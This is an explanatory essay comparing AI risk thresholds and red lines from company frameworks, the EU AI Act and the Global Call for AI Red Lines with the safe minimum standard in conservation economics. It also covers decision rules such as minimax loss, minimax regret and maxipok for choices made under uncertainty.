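# AI risk thresholds and red lines compared with the safe minimum standard and maxipok

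## Three kinds of limit on AI and the question of what rule they follow

Limits on AI risk are rules that treat a danger, or a use of AI, as too harmful to accept. Three prominent kinds date from 2024 and 2025. AI companies promised to set levels of risk beyond which they would hold a model back, the European Union banned a short list of AI practices, and a campaign with more than 300 prominent signatories called on governments to agree on international "red lines". By then conservation economists had spent about seventy years discussing a similar rule, the safe minimum standard, for things such as species and groundwater basins, which may never recover if people deplete them too far. The AI limits resemble it on the surface, since they are also set short of a loss that may be permanent. Whether they follow the same rule depends largely on what happens when keeping to the limit becomes very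 expensive, which their wording often leaves open.

### The limits, with an example of each

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments about frontier AI. The term covers general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced existing models, so what counts as frontier AI changes as the technology improves. Under the commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable". Such thresholds are familiar in other areas. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD compares them to the point at which a run of hot days becomes a heatwave or rising water becomes a flood.

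Help with biological weapons is the standard example. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sorts models into three tiers. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. Reaching Tier 2 requires OpenAI to examine its mitigations, the measures that make a harm less likely or less severe, but does not by itself prevent deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has a very similar threshold, lists several mitigations for this danger: classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls for trusted users, and bounties for people who find ways around the safeguards. If the risk that remains after mitigation, called the residual risk, exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI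 does not deploy the model until further mitigations have reduced it to an acceptable level.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, instead prohibits certain uses of AI. Article 5 lists them, and social scoring is probably the best known. A town council would break that ban if it used AI to score residents on everyday behaviour unrelated to housing, such as returning library books late, and then refused housing to those with low scores. The ban applies to simple and advanced systems alike, so nobody has to measure how capable the model is.

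A red line is a prohibition that its supporters mean to hold under all circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, urges governments to reach an international agreement on such prohibitions, backed by enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular list, but its examples include a ban on giving an AI system nuclear launch authority. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already endorsed the principle of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, as The News International reports in *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

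### The conservation rule and maxipok

The safe minimum standard is the rule of keeping a resource above the zone where its loss may become irreversible. Most versions allow an exception when the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large. This exception comes from Bishop's *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), an article on how public agencies should decide about species near extinction. The rule sets a floor, and a limit on AI risk is the same thing seen as a ceiling. An AI developer keeps the risk from its models below some level, just as a fishery authority keeps the stock of fish above one.

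An irreversible loss, in the plainest sense, is one that nobody can undo, such as extinction. Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, point out that the economist who founded the rule, Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, also counted a loss as irreversible if reversing it was physically possible but uneconomic, which depends on a society's technology, wants and institutions as well as on biology. Both senses apply to AI. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people will copy them, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. If a company or government has come to rely on an unsafe system, it could still remove the system, but perhaps at a price few would pay.

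Maxipok, a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A war that killed tens of millions of people would not qualify if civilisation later recovered. AI limits generally cover much smaller harms. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Because a loss can be irreversible without being existential, a person who cared only about maxipok could be indifferent to much of what the AI limits forbid.

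The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £50,000, with nothing lost otherwise, has an expected value of minus £50. This calculation requires a probability for each outcome. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. An insurer with decades of records on house fires can price a policy, but conservation officials often have no comparable evidence about whether a damaged ecosystem will recover. Seidl and Tisdell note that in such a situation they must rely on judgement, intuition and common sense.

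It is debatable how far AI risk belongs in this category. A developer can list what might happen if novices had expert help with pathogens, from nothing to a lethal epidemic, but there is no long record of past cases from which to estimate the probabilities. OpenAI nonetheless estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It also leaves safety margins, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. These precautions suggest that it does not fully trust its estimates.

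### Three ways a limit can treat cost

Keeping to a limit means giving up something, such as money, time, or a benefit that people would otherwise have had. For example, suppose Anna has a rule not to drive after drinking, and she has had two glasses of wine at a friend's house in the countryside. If the wine adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that would do £1 million of harm, it adds £100 to the expected harm of driving.

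Anna may weigh the cost every time. If a taxi costs £20, she takes it, because £20 is less than £100. If the only taxi costs £150, she drives. This is a weighed limit, and for her it is little more than a reminder to compare the two amounts.

She may instead ignore the cost unless it is extreme. She then pays the £150 without calculating whether it is worth it, or sleeps on the sofa and misses a morning's work. But if her friend collapses with a heart attack and no ambulance can come for an hour, she drives to the hospital. Her limit has a cost override, which lets her breach it when keeping it would cost too much.

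Or she may never count the cost. She does not drive even then, and hopes that the ambulance comes sooner. Her limit is absolute.

| What it costs Anna to keep the rule | Weighed limit | Limit with a cost override | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A £20 taxi | Does not drive | Does not drive | Does not drive |
| A £150 taxi | Drives | Does not drive | Does not drive |
| Her friend may die | Drives | Drives | Does not drive |

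These positions also appear in the philosophical debate over deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* discusses the stock case of torturing one innocent person to save many others from a hidden nuclear device. An absolutist refuses no matter how many people would be saved, in the spirit of Kant's remark that it would be better for the whole people to perish than for injustice to be done. A "threshold deontologist" refuses to torture one person to save two but may agree in order to save a thousand. A third group treats duties as provisional. On one reading of that view, any sufficiently good consequence can outweigh a duty, which is close to weighing good against harm in every case.

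All three positions face objections. Many people find the absolutist's answer to the torture case so absurd that they reject the whole view. The threshold view avoids that objection, but its defenders have to explain why the override starts at a thousand lives and not at nine hundred, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as the view's foremost difficulty. It may also seem to permit someone who is one life short of the threshold to put another person in danger so that the override applies. Any institution that may breach its own limit when costs are extreme probably faces a milder version of this problem, since it has a motive to describe its costs as extreme. The weighed limit is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it. Under Knightian uncertainty, Anna doesn't have the probabilities she needs to calculate the £100 that she compares with the fare.

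The extreme point can differ from one limit to another. On what philosophers call the sliding-scale version, the graver the wrong, the more must be at stake before anyone may commit it. Applied to AI, this would mean that stakes high enough to excuse a minor breach of privacy law would fall far short of excusing the release of a model that could help start an epidemic. However, it may be possible to show that the sliding scale always gives the same verdicts as a form of weighing that gives one side much more weight. In that case, a weighed limit would differ only in degree from one that gives way only at an extreme point.

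Mitigation is easy to confuse with a cost override, which accepts a danger without removing it. If Anna waits until she is sober and then drives home, she has made no exception to her rule, because the danger that the rule was about has gone. Similarly, the phrase "unless adequately mitigated" in the Seoul text allows a company to deploy a capable model after making it safe enough, but not to deploy an unsafe one because safety is expensive.

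The other kind of weighing happens when a limit is first set. Many countries allow drivers a small amount of alcohol. Their legislators presumably chose the limit partly by weighing the inconvenience of a total ban against the accidents it would prevent. A driver caught above that limit still can't use the expense of a taxi as a defense. A limit can thus be set by weighing trade-offs and still be absolute, or nearly so, for the people who must obey it. Anyone classifying an AI limit therefore has to ask separately whether trade-offs helped set it and whether they can excuse breaking it.

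### Why identical wording is not enough

When keeping a limit requires little sacrifice, people's behaviour doesn't show which of the three kinds it is. In the row with the £20 taxi, Anna does the same thing under all three. Behaviour differs only as the sacrifice grows, and by then it is late to discover that people had understood the rule differently.

Two AI developers could publish the same commitment, act on it differently, and each claim to have kept it. Suppose both have written, "We will not deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable." Each has a new model that can help novices make a biological weapon, and in each case testers have found a way round the safeguards. If the repair takes a week, both companies wait. But suppose it takes a year, and a competitor with weaker safeguards is about to release an equally capable model. One developer concludes that the risk is acceptable,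 all things considered, because waiting a year would lose it most of its business and leave the public with the competitor's less safe model, so it deploys. The other takes "unacceptable" to describe the danger alone, which has not changed, and holds its model back for the year.

Words such as "intolerable" and "unacceptable" do little to settle which rule a limit follows. The Seoul text calls the risk intolerable, whereas Bishop's version of the conservation rule says the cost of protection may be "unacceptably large". The conservation rule therefore explicitly allows that some costs are too high, though it leaves the figure to later judgement. A text that calls only the risk intolerable leaves open whether any cost would be too high, so a reader can take it as refusing to count cost or as leaving room to count it later. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* comes closer to ruling out any weighing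 of cost, because it defines red lines as prohibitions on what is too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

Even there, the limit would be tested under great pressure. According to The News International, an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with only minutes to decide. A government that had promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch might then fear that its leaders would be dead or out of contact before they could answer an attack. An absolute promise would require the government to accept that danger, but if the promise carries a cost override, the government may hand the decision to a machine and regard this as an exception it had always been entitled to make. An adversary who has read only the promise cannot know which to expect.

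## How the safe minimum standard works

Conservation economists disagree in the same way about the safe minimum standard, which Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in *Resource Conservation* in 1952. Some later economists have read it as absolute, while others think it gives way when protection costs too much. Ciriacy-Wantrup was a German farm economist who became disaffected with Nazi Germany and joined the University of California in 1938 (Vaughn 1997, *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*). He understood conservation as shifting the use of a resource towards the future, and depletion as shifting it towards the present.

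### From a renewable resource to a floor

The rule applies only to some resources. *Dollars and Sense in Conservation* (Ciriacy-Wantrup, 1951), a circular for farmers, sorts resources by how use affects later supply. Metal ores do not renew themselves. Sunlight does, but people cannot change how much of it arrives. Soil, timber and animals renew themselves at a rate that depends on how people treat them, and some of these have a "danger zone", which he called the critical zone in the book. If the supply falls below this zone, people can restore it only at great cost or not at all. After hunters destroyed the passenger pigeon's breeding stock, for example, no later restraint could bring the species back.

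Seidl and Tisdell explain the critical zone with a curve that plots the cost of restoring a resource against how much of it remains. Restoring a slightly depleted resource is cheap, but the cost rises with further depletion until it reaches a threshold where restoration costs more than it is worth. The critical zone lies just above that threshold. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, so the edges of the zone are uncertain too. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted people to stay out of the zone, which puts the floor at its upper edge or higher.

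More research would not easily remove the uncertainty. Populations differ in their genetics, demography and surroundings, so biologists would have to study each one separately to find its threshold. Seidl and Tisdell criticise several economists of the 1990s for leaving out the critical zone and assuming that an analyst can calculate the threshold and allow depletion up to it.

The size of the margin depends on how bad the worst years are and on how much people insist on taking. Randall works this out in *Ecological Policies for an Age of Political and Social Fragmentation*, using a model in which each generation decides how much of a resource to leave for the next. In an invented example, the fish in a fishery can replace themselves in an average year as long as the villagers leave 400 tonnes at the end of the season. If the villagers leave less, the stock shrinks to nothing, even if nobody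 catches another fish. If every year were average, 400 tonnes would be the minimum standard. But in the worst years the fish need to start from 600 tonnes just to replace themselves, so a manager who wants to be sure that they survive leaves 600 tonnes, which is the safe minimum standard.

Leaving 600 tonnes saves the fish but may not feed the village. If the villagers must catch 100 tonnes a year to avoid severe hardship, they have to leave enough fish, perhaps 750 tonnes, for the stock to grow by 100 tonnes even in the worst year. If they refuse to live on less than 150 tonnes a year, the floor rises to perhaps 850. Randall concludes that a society with little tolerance for sacrifice needs a higher floor, and therefore has to start conserving earlier, while the stock is still large.

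Once people have chosen a floor, economists can help them find the cheapest way to keep to it. According to Seidl and Tisdell, Ciriacy-Wantrup thought supporters of a conservation practice have to show both that it works and that no other practice achieves the same result for less. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, compare the standard to a cap on a continent's total sulphur dioxide emissions, which a government can meet with taxes, tradable permits or rules about equipment. They think "safe minimum state" might have been a better name, because economists associate "standard" with regulations that specify which technology a power plant must install.

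### Why irreversibility is economic, and why practices matter more than quantities

Ciriacy-Wantrup counted losses that are too expensive to reverse as irreversible, so his floor is higher than one based on biology alone. A lower floor could allow losses that people could undo in theory but never would in practice.

Farmland lost to development is an example of damage that is physically reversible but probably too expensive to undo. Ciriacy-Wantrup (1964), in *The "New" Competition for Land and Some Implications for Public Policy*, warned that housing, freeways and airports were permanently taking California's best irrigated land. All the urban growth in the Santa Clara Valley since 1947 would have fitted into 26 square miles, but developers had scattered it so widely that every square mile of the 200-square-mile valley contained part of at least one subdivision. A demolition crew could break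 up the concrete, but somebody would first have to buy out the residents and rehouse them, and growing fruit and vegetables would be unlikely to repay the expense.

Changes in technology, wants or institutions can therefore move the threshold. Cheaper demolition would make the farmland easier to recover. If Californians came to care more about local orchards, they might pay more to get them back, and a public body with the power to buy up scattered plots could recover land that no single farmer could. Biologists and soil scientists can't locate the threshold alone, because it also depends on what people value and what their institutions can do. Seidl and Tisdell infer that communities should usually set such standards locally or regionally.

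Under this definition, someone who expects technology to improve can argue that almost any loss will be reversible one day. Ciriacy-Wantrup partly dealt with this problem by defining the critical zone in terms of "presently foreseeable conditions", so that a developer cannot appeal to an invention that nobody has made yet.

He also doubted that a single number could usually express the standard, since the physical conditions that lead to irreversible loss vary so much from one resource to another. He preferred to define it by the practices people should follow or the conditions they should maintain. The 1951 circular points out that ploughing up and down a hill may damage the soil more than removing nutrients with the harvest does. A rule to plough along the contour would prevent much of this damage, which a limit on the harvest would not. Similarly, wildlife managers can keep people away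 from a rare bird's nests without knowing how many birds the species needs to survive.

Practices are also easier to check. Seidl and Tisdell note that communities sharing a resource tend to regulate how, when and where members use it, and seldom how much each person takes. A fisherman can see that his neighbour has gone out in the closed season, but can't easily weigh the neighbour's catch. But people may follow every practice and still lose the resource, so somebody has to keep checking its condition.

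### When the floor becomes expensive

Seidl and Tisdell quote Ciriacy-Wantrup as saying that the standard should be realised "under all conditions". Read alone, this describes an absolute limit, but he also assumed that the cost would be small. Bishop (1972), in *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor*, explains that Ciriacy-Wantrup meant small in itself, small compared with the losses avoided, and small compared with what countries spend on defence and public health. The assumption holds only if human activity is causing the depletion and people act in time with the right tools. If the cost stays small, nobody has a reason to ask for an exception, so Ciriacy-Wantrup may not have thought he needed one.

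Later economists disagree about how literally to take him. Seidl and Tisdell treat "under all conditions" as part of the original rule. Randall attributes to him an exception for "immoderate" costs. Bishop and Scott observe that he called the standard an objective of conservation policy and presume that other objectives could take precedence.

The 1964 article fits the more flexible reading better. Ciriacy-Wantrup compared the standard to insurance. The premium for keeping the farmland was the extra cost of building on the foothills instead, though savings on flood control, drainage and sewage might offset some or all of it. He compared the rough size of this premium with the largest possible loss before he recommended paying it, which he would not have needed to do if he thought any premium was worth paying.

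The assumption that the standard costs little to meet has also become harder to defend. Seidl and Tisdell point out that most conservation problems of the 1950s and 1960s were local, and that meeting the standard may cost much more now that environmental damage is global.

By 1977 only about 50 California condors remained, and their last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas. *The Economics of Endangered Species* (Bishop, 1977) put the cost of protecting them at less than $3 million a year, mostly from leaving the oil in the ground. That was perhaps one per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum. Every version of the rule favours protecting the condor at that cost, but the versions lead to different decisions if the oil is worth much more, say $3 billion a year.

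Read literally, Ciriacy-Wantrup's standard rules out drilling for the oil, but Bishop might let the company drill. He compared the decision to that of a homeowner, who usually buys fire insurance when it is cheap but may accept the risk when the premium becomes unacceptably large. He added this exception partly because the game-theory argument for the standard, taken strictly, would require almost any sacrifice smaller than the worst possible loss.

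In a 1995 article that Bishop and Scott discuss, Alan Randall and Michael Farmer proposed keeping the protection in force until after "a serious and searching decision process". American law on endangered species gives a similar task to a high-level committee. Randall and Farmer wanted to put biodiversity beyond routine trade-offs, in which giving up 90 cents' worth of it for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. Even if an analyst valued the condor at $2.9 billion a year, the oil company could not win merely because its oil was worth $100 million more.

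Randall thinks some exception is essential because the present generation cannot sign an enforceable contract with its descendants. Only conscience holds people to the standard, so they will probably abandon it if it requires more than they are willing and able to bear. Critics object that it is inconsistent to use ordinary economic reasoning above the floor but drop it at the floor. Farmer and Randall (1998), in *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard*, answer that economists' usual measure of social welfare may be incomplete, and that many moral positions support the switch.

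Bryan Norton and Michael Toman (1997) divide decisions into two tiers. Markets and ordinary regulation handle choices whose effects are modest or short-lived, such as a drilling lease in an area with no rare wildlife. If a lease might wipe out the condor, a public decision determines whether to apply the standard. Officials making routine choices cannot overrule that decision, although it may be a decision not to protect the condor. One difficulty is that somebody has to assign each lease to a tier before anyone has studied it closely, and the oil company would prefer the routine tier.

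Bishop and Scott's "soft constraint" is the weakest version of the standard because it forbids nothing. Economists assume for the sake of analysis that society will save the condor, then work out and report the cost so that politicians can decide whether to pay it. Bishop and Scott regard this as the least that mainstream economists should accept, and they also defend the standard as a real objective of policy towards endangered species.

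### Who decides that the cost is too high, and who pays it

None of these economists gives a sum at which the exception begins. Bishop calculated the cost of protection by subtracting its measurable benefits, such as recreation, from what society would gain from development. If development would bring in $3 million a year and protecting the condor would bring in $2 million, protection costs $1 million a year. A cost-benefit analyst would then ask whether the benefits nobody can measure, such as the chance that the condor's genes prove useful to science, are probably worth at least $1 million a year. Bishop instead asked whether people today are willing to give up that amount for later generations. He acknowledged that, in practice, both approaches allow development only if the cost of protection is unacceptably large.

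Seidl and Tisdell object that Bishop's exception therefore brought back cost-benefit analysis. Several economists of the 1990s concluded that cost-benefit analysis could determine when a cost was unacceptable. One of them, John Rolfe, thought the standard's main use might be to flag cases for closer study. Relying on cost-benefit analysis in this way undermines the standard's original purpose. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted a floor because he thought nobody could reliably value the possible loss, and he did not believe analysts could solve this by taking the most probable value and reducing it for uncertainty. If an analyst could show that $3 billion was more than the condor was worth, no floor would have been needed.

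Bishop had tried to prevent this reading. Seidl and Tisdell acknowledge that he wrote, immediately after stating the exception in the 1978 article, that deciding what cost is unacceptably large goes beyond economics. Bishop treated it as a question of how to distribute costs between generations. The economist's job was to estimate the cost and help people see it in perspective, which is why he brought up chewing gum. So the objection is stronger against the economists who followed him than against Bishop. Still, he left the decision to "established institutions" without saying how they should make it, and economists already had a method to offer them.

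A cost can also be unacceptable to one group and minor for another. In a 1992 book that Seidl and Tisdell cite, the German economist Ulrich Hampicke asked for whom the cost was unacceptable. If a government stops poor farmers from clearing a forest, they may go hungry, although richer citizens could compensate them at little cost to each. Hampicke argued that in many such cases a fairer distribution of wealth would remove the reason for an exception. His argument doesn't help when the cost would be unacceptable however people shared it, or when those who could pay refuse to. But it gives a reason to be suspicious when an AI company calls a delay too expensive, since its shareholders may bear most of the cost of waiting while the public bears much of the risk of release.

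Seidl and Tisdell also think that a safe minimum standard shifts the burden of proof. People who want to stop a project usually have to show that it will do harm, but under the standard, the oil company has to show that drilling will not harm the condor before it may begin. Critics say that absolute proof of harmlessness is impossible, so the requirement would block a great deal of economic activity. Seidl and Tisdell reply that who must prove something is a separate question from how strong the proof must be. An agency could ask the company to show only that serious disturbance is very unlikely.

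How much the shift matters depends on the strength of proof required. The company can drill almost as easily as before if weak evidence is enough, but requiring near-certainty would more or less ban drilling. Bishop and Scott's discussion of trust law suggests a demanding standard of proof. Trustees must take fewer risks with other people's property than with their own, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has described preserving the assets as a trustee's primary duty. People living today could be seen as trustees for later generations, who cannot object to decisions made now.

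A company that fails to show that drilling is harmless could still argue that protecting the condor costs too much. Under Randall and Farmer's version, the protection would stay in place unless that argument succeeded in the special process, so the company would in effect have to prove that the cost is too high.

### Six features to look for in an AI limit

A limit on AI follows the conservation rule to the extent that it has these features:

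1. Irreversible loss. The limit guards against something that people could not undo, or could undo only at a price that they would not pay. The release of a dangerous model's weights qualifies. An offensive chatbot reply, which the company can delete and apologise for, generally does not.
2. An uncertain threshold with a margin. The people who set the limit accept that they don't know exactly where the danger begins, and they stop well before the point where they think it might.
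3. No reliance on probabilities. The limit applies even if nobody can estimate how likely the harm is. A company that holds a model back only when its estimate of the risk exceeds some figure is using a different kind of rule.
4. A cost presumed small. Those who set the limit expect that keeping it will usually be cheap, provided that they act early. A developer that plans its safeguards before training a model has better grounds for this expectation than one that starts a week before launch.
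5. The burden of proof on whoever would breach the limit. The developer has to show that going ahead is safe enough, and a regulator or critic does not have to show that it is dangerous.
6. Override only by an exceptional public decision. This comes from Randall and Farmer and from Norton and Toman, and a limit that is truly absolute lacks it because it has no override at all. A company that waives its own limit at a private board meeting does not satisfy it either, however long the board deliberates.

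## Why set a floor when probabilities are unknown

Ciriacy-Wantrup developed the safe minimum standard soon after game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, gave economists a way to analyse decisions without probabilities. Bishop and Scott report that he called the standard a relative of the solution to a game of "man playing against nature". In such a game, a person chooses an option, such as logging a forest or leaving it alone, without knowing which of several states of the world is real or how likely each one is.

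Economists have applied two rules to these games. Under minimax loss, a person chooses the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. The same rule applied to gains is called maximin. Under minimax regret, a person chooses the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice for the state that occurs. Somebody who paid £100 for fire insurance in a year without a fire has a regret of £100, because the best choice would have been to buy none.

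### Two games with opposite answers

Suppose a valley holds the last population of a wild plant. Preserving the plant costs $1 billion, because loggers must leave the valley's timber standing. A disease would do $10 billion of harm unless doctors could make a cure from the plant.

Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, pointed out that economists can use either of two games to model the decision whether to preserve an endangered plant that might cure a disease. In the insurance game, the plant would certainly cure the disease, but nobody knows whether the disease will ever break out. In the lottery game, the disease is certain to break out, but nobody knows whether the plant will cure it.

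| Game and choice | Loss if the plant does not matter | Loss if the plant matters | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance game: preserve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insurance game: log | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Lottery game: preserve | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Lottery game: log | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In the insurance game, the largest possible loss is 1 from preserving the plant and 10 from logging, so the minimax loss rule favours preservation. Bishop had relied on this game in 1978. In the lottery game, people who preserve the plant may give up the timber and still suffer the disease, for a total loss of 11. The largest possible loss from logging is 10, so the same rule favours extinction, and would do so even if preservation cost only one dollar.

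Rogers and Sinden (1993), in *The Safe Minimum Standard for Environmental Choices*, set out both games with the benefit of logging counted as a gain. This lowers every figure within a game by the same amount, so the choices stay the same. They thought neither game captured the problem better than the other. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory could not justify the safe minimum standard, despite its intuitive appeal.

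The difficulty also arises outside species conservation. *Classical decision rules and adaptation to climate change* (Clarke, 2008) found that minimax loss supports paying for adaptation if adaptation is sure to work. If adaptation might fail, the rule opposes paying for it, however little it costs and however terrible the catastrophe. An AI developer also faces a lottery game if it expects a rival to cause the same harm whatever the developer does.

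### Regret as a repair

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, argued that Ready and Bishop had used the wrong rule. Minimax regret favours preservation in both games. If preservation costs C and the plant could avert a loss of L, someone who preserves a plant that turns out not to matter regrets spending C. Someone who logs the valley and then needs the plant has lost L but saved C, so the regret is L − C. Preservation has the smaller worst regret if C is less than L − C, which means L must be more than 2C. Clarke derives the same condition for climate adaptation. With L at 10, the rule favours saving the plant at any cost below 5.

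Palmini also appealed to one of the axioms that the mathematician John Milnor used to compare rules of this kind in *Games Against Nature* (1951). The axiom, bonus invariance, requires that a choice not change if every option gains or loses the same amount in one state of the world. Minimax loss violates it. In the table, adding 10 to both insurance-game losses in the column where the plant does not matter produces the lottery game exactly. The extra 10 is harm from a disease that nobody could have prevented, so it gives no reason to prefer either option, yet it reverses the choice under minimax loss. It does not affect the choice under minimax regret, because it cancels out when regret is calculated.

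This is a good answer to Ready and Bishop, but adding an option nobody would choose can change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose preserving the plant costs 4. The worst regret is then 4 for preservation and 6 for logging, so the rule selects preservation. Now the logging company proposes a more drastic plan, which would earn an extra 5 if the plant does not matter but cause a loss of 20 if it does. If the plant does not matter, the regret from preserving it rises to 9, because people could have had the extra 5 as well. The worst regret from ordinary logging is still 6. The drastic plan has a worst regret of 16, so the rule rejects it, but adding it has switched the decision from preservation to ordinary logging, which a company that understood the rule could exploit.

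Both rules also require some idea of how large L is, even though they need no probabilities. Seidl and Tisdell object that Palmini's version still depends on approximate costs and benefits, which nobody can reliably estimate for an irreversible loss. Rogers and Sinden faced this problem in Chaelundi State Forest in New South Wales. Leaving 561 hectares of old-growth forest unlogged would have cost local sawmills an estimated $900,000 in profit and eliminated four forestry jobs. The area contained 18 threatened or rare species. In their insurance game, the answer depended on whether losing the species was worse than losing the money and the jobs, so they surveyed residents of two nearby towns. A majority were willing to give up some regional income to ensure that endangered species survived. The survey is useful evidence of what the residents would accept, but provides little evidence of what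 the species may be worth to people in 2150.

### Is it irrational to plan for the worst?

The oldest objection to minimax loss is that it is too pessimistic. Assuming the worst makes sense against an opponent in a game such as chess, but nature isn't trying to hurt anyone, as the economist Clem Tisdell pointed out in 1990. The rule also makes people pay far too much for safety. In the insurance game, they would have to preserve the plant at a cost of 9.99 even if an outbreak were a remote possibility. Bishop had added his exception partly for this reason.

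Bishop and Scott reply that the rule is at least not irrational. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz (1972) asked how a rational person would choose with no information about which state of the world is more likely. Using four axioms that Bishop and Scott consider sensible, Arrow and Hurwicz showed that such a person would look only at each option's best and worst outcomes. Minimax loss meets this condition, but so does maximax, which chooses the option with the best possible outcome and would favor logging the valley. The result therefore permits caution but doesn't require it. It doesn't help Palmini either, because minimax regret depends on what the other options would have yielded as well as on each option's own best and worst outcomes.

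A critic may prefer to assign equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one outcome more likely than another. Bishop and Scott answer with the example of a proposed dam that would cool a river. If the water becomes too cold, a species of fish will be unable to spawn, but hydrologists cannot predict whether the temperature will fall that far. Sediment might also create new spawning grounds in warmer water downstream, though nobody knows whether it will or whether the fish would use them. An analyst who lists two outcomes, extinction and survival, gives extinction a probability of one half. Another analyst lists three: extinction, survival because the water stays warm enough, and survival because of the new spawning grounds. The probability of extinction falls to one third, although nothing about the river has changed.

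The difference could decide whether the dam goes ahead. If losing the fish would cost 10 and cancelling the dam would cost 4, the first analyst expects a loss of 5 from building and recommends cancellation. The second expects a loss of about 3.3 and recommends building. Minimax regret recommends cancellation however many ways the fish might survive, because the worst regret is 4 from cancelling and 6 from building. But its condition that L exceed 2C is the same one an analyst would reach by assuming a 50 per cent chance that protection turns out to matter. Clarke notes that the rule implicitly treats the states as equally probable. This makes it quite cautious about remote dangers, and a critic could fairly ask why it should treat them like even chances.

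People often know something about the probabilities without being able to give a single figure. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) developed one rule for this situation. Roughly, a cautious person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable one. Suppose botanists think the chance that the plant will matter is between 5 and 30 per cent. In the insurance game, logging has an expected loss of up to 3, so they would pay up to 3 to preserve the plant. This rule is much more moderate than minimax loss, but it does not remove Ready and Bishop's difficulty. In the lottery game, the least favourable assumption for preservation is that the plant has only a 5 per cent chance of providing a cure, so the botanists would pay no more than 0.5.

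Woodward and Bishop (1997) argued from this literature that a person can choose rationally without probabilities, and that inventing probabilities for the sake of a calculation may itself be irrational. They took the fact that minimax-like rules satisfy axioms of rationality as support for the safe minimum standard. That inference seems too strong. The axioms allow an agency to be cautious when it lacks probabilities, but an agency that took more risk could also satisfy some of them.

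### When nobody can list the outcomes

All of these rules assume that people can list every possible outcome. Bishop and Scott think this is unrealistic for endangered species. They use "nescience" to mean that some possible outcomes are unknown as well as the probabilities, which is a deeper ignorance than Knightian uncertainty.

It is hard to foresee which species will prove useful. Some American states once paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs as pests, but medical researchers later found that the crabs could help detect bacterial toxins. Bishop gave this example in 1977, when scientists had screened only about 2 per cent of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. He thought social change was just as hard to foresee. The bison was once the basis of the Plains Indians' whole economy, but a little over a century later it was used mainly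 as a tourist attraction and a source of genes for cattle breeders.

Nescience is a problem for calculating expected values. The probabilities of the known outcomes must add up to one minus the probability of a surprise, and nobody can estimate the probability of something they haven't thought of. It is also a problem for minimax loss, because the worst outcome on the list may not be the worst that could happen. Bishop and Scott admit this, and they also doubt that people should base their decisions entirely on the worst consequence anyone can imagine.

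In 1991 the economist Charles Perrings proposed a compromise in which decision-makers would use ordinary probabilities where experience supports them. For other outcomes, they would take the largest loss they found believable and add it to the expected costs. Bishop and Scott reply that what people find believable will change as they learn more, so a sensible agency would allow for losses that seem far-fetched today.

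Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people cannot solve most real problems in full and have to act on simplified models of them. Bishop and Scott suggest that the safe minimum standard, used within Norton and Toman's two tiers, could be a sensible rule of thumb for people in this position. But Bishop and Scott acknowledge that a proper theory of choice under nescience does not exist yet, so their argument is a reason to adopt a floor provisionally and falls well short of a proof. It also does not establish how much the agency should be willing to pay to stay above the floor.

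### Duties to people who are not yet here

A different defence starts from what people owe to later generations. Farmer and Randall (1998) consider an economy on course to exhaust something vital to decent human survival, where people who disagree about moral theory could still agree to stop in time. Someone who judges acts by their consequences may want to prevent the suffering, while someone who believes in strict duties may think it wrong to leave others without the means to live. A third person may ask what rules everybody would accept without knowing which generation they would belong to. Randall and Farmer (1995) had already found that three major schools of ethics all supported considering a safe minimum standard.

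This argument does not need a probability for each outcome, and it explains why a floor might sit at the level of basic needs. It is strongest for things like soil and fresh water. It less clearly covers an obscure beetle, since people could probably live decently without most individual species. People alive today have basic needs too, so the moral reasons for the floor also support an exception when keeping to it would leave them destitute.

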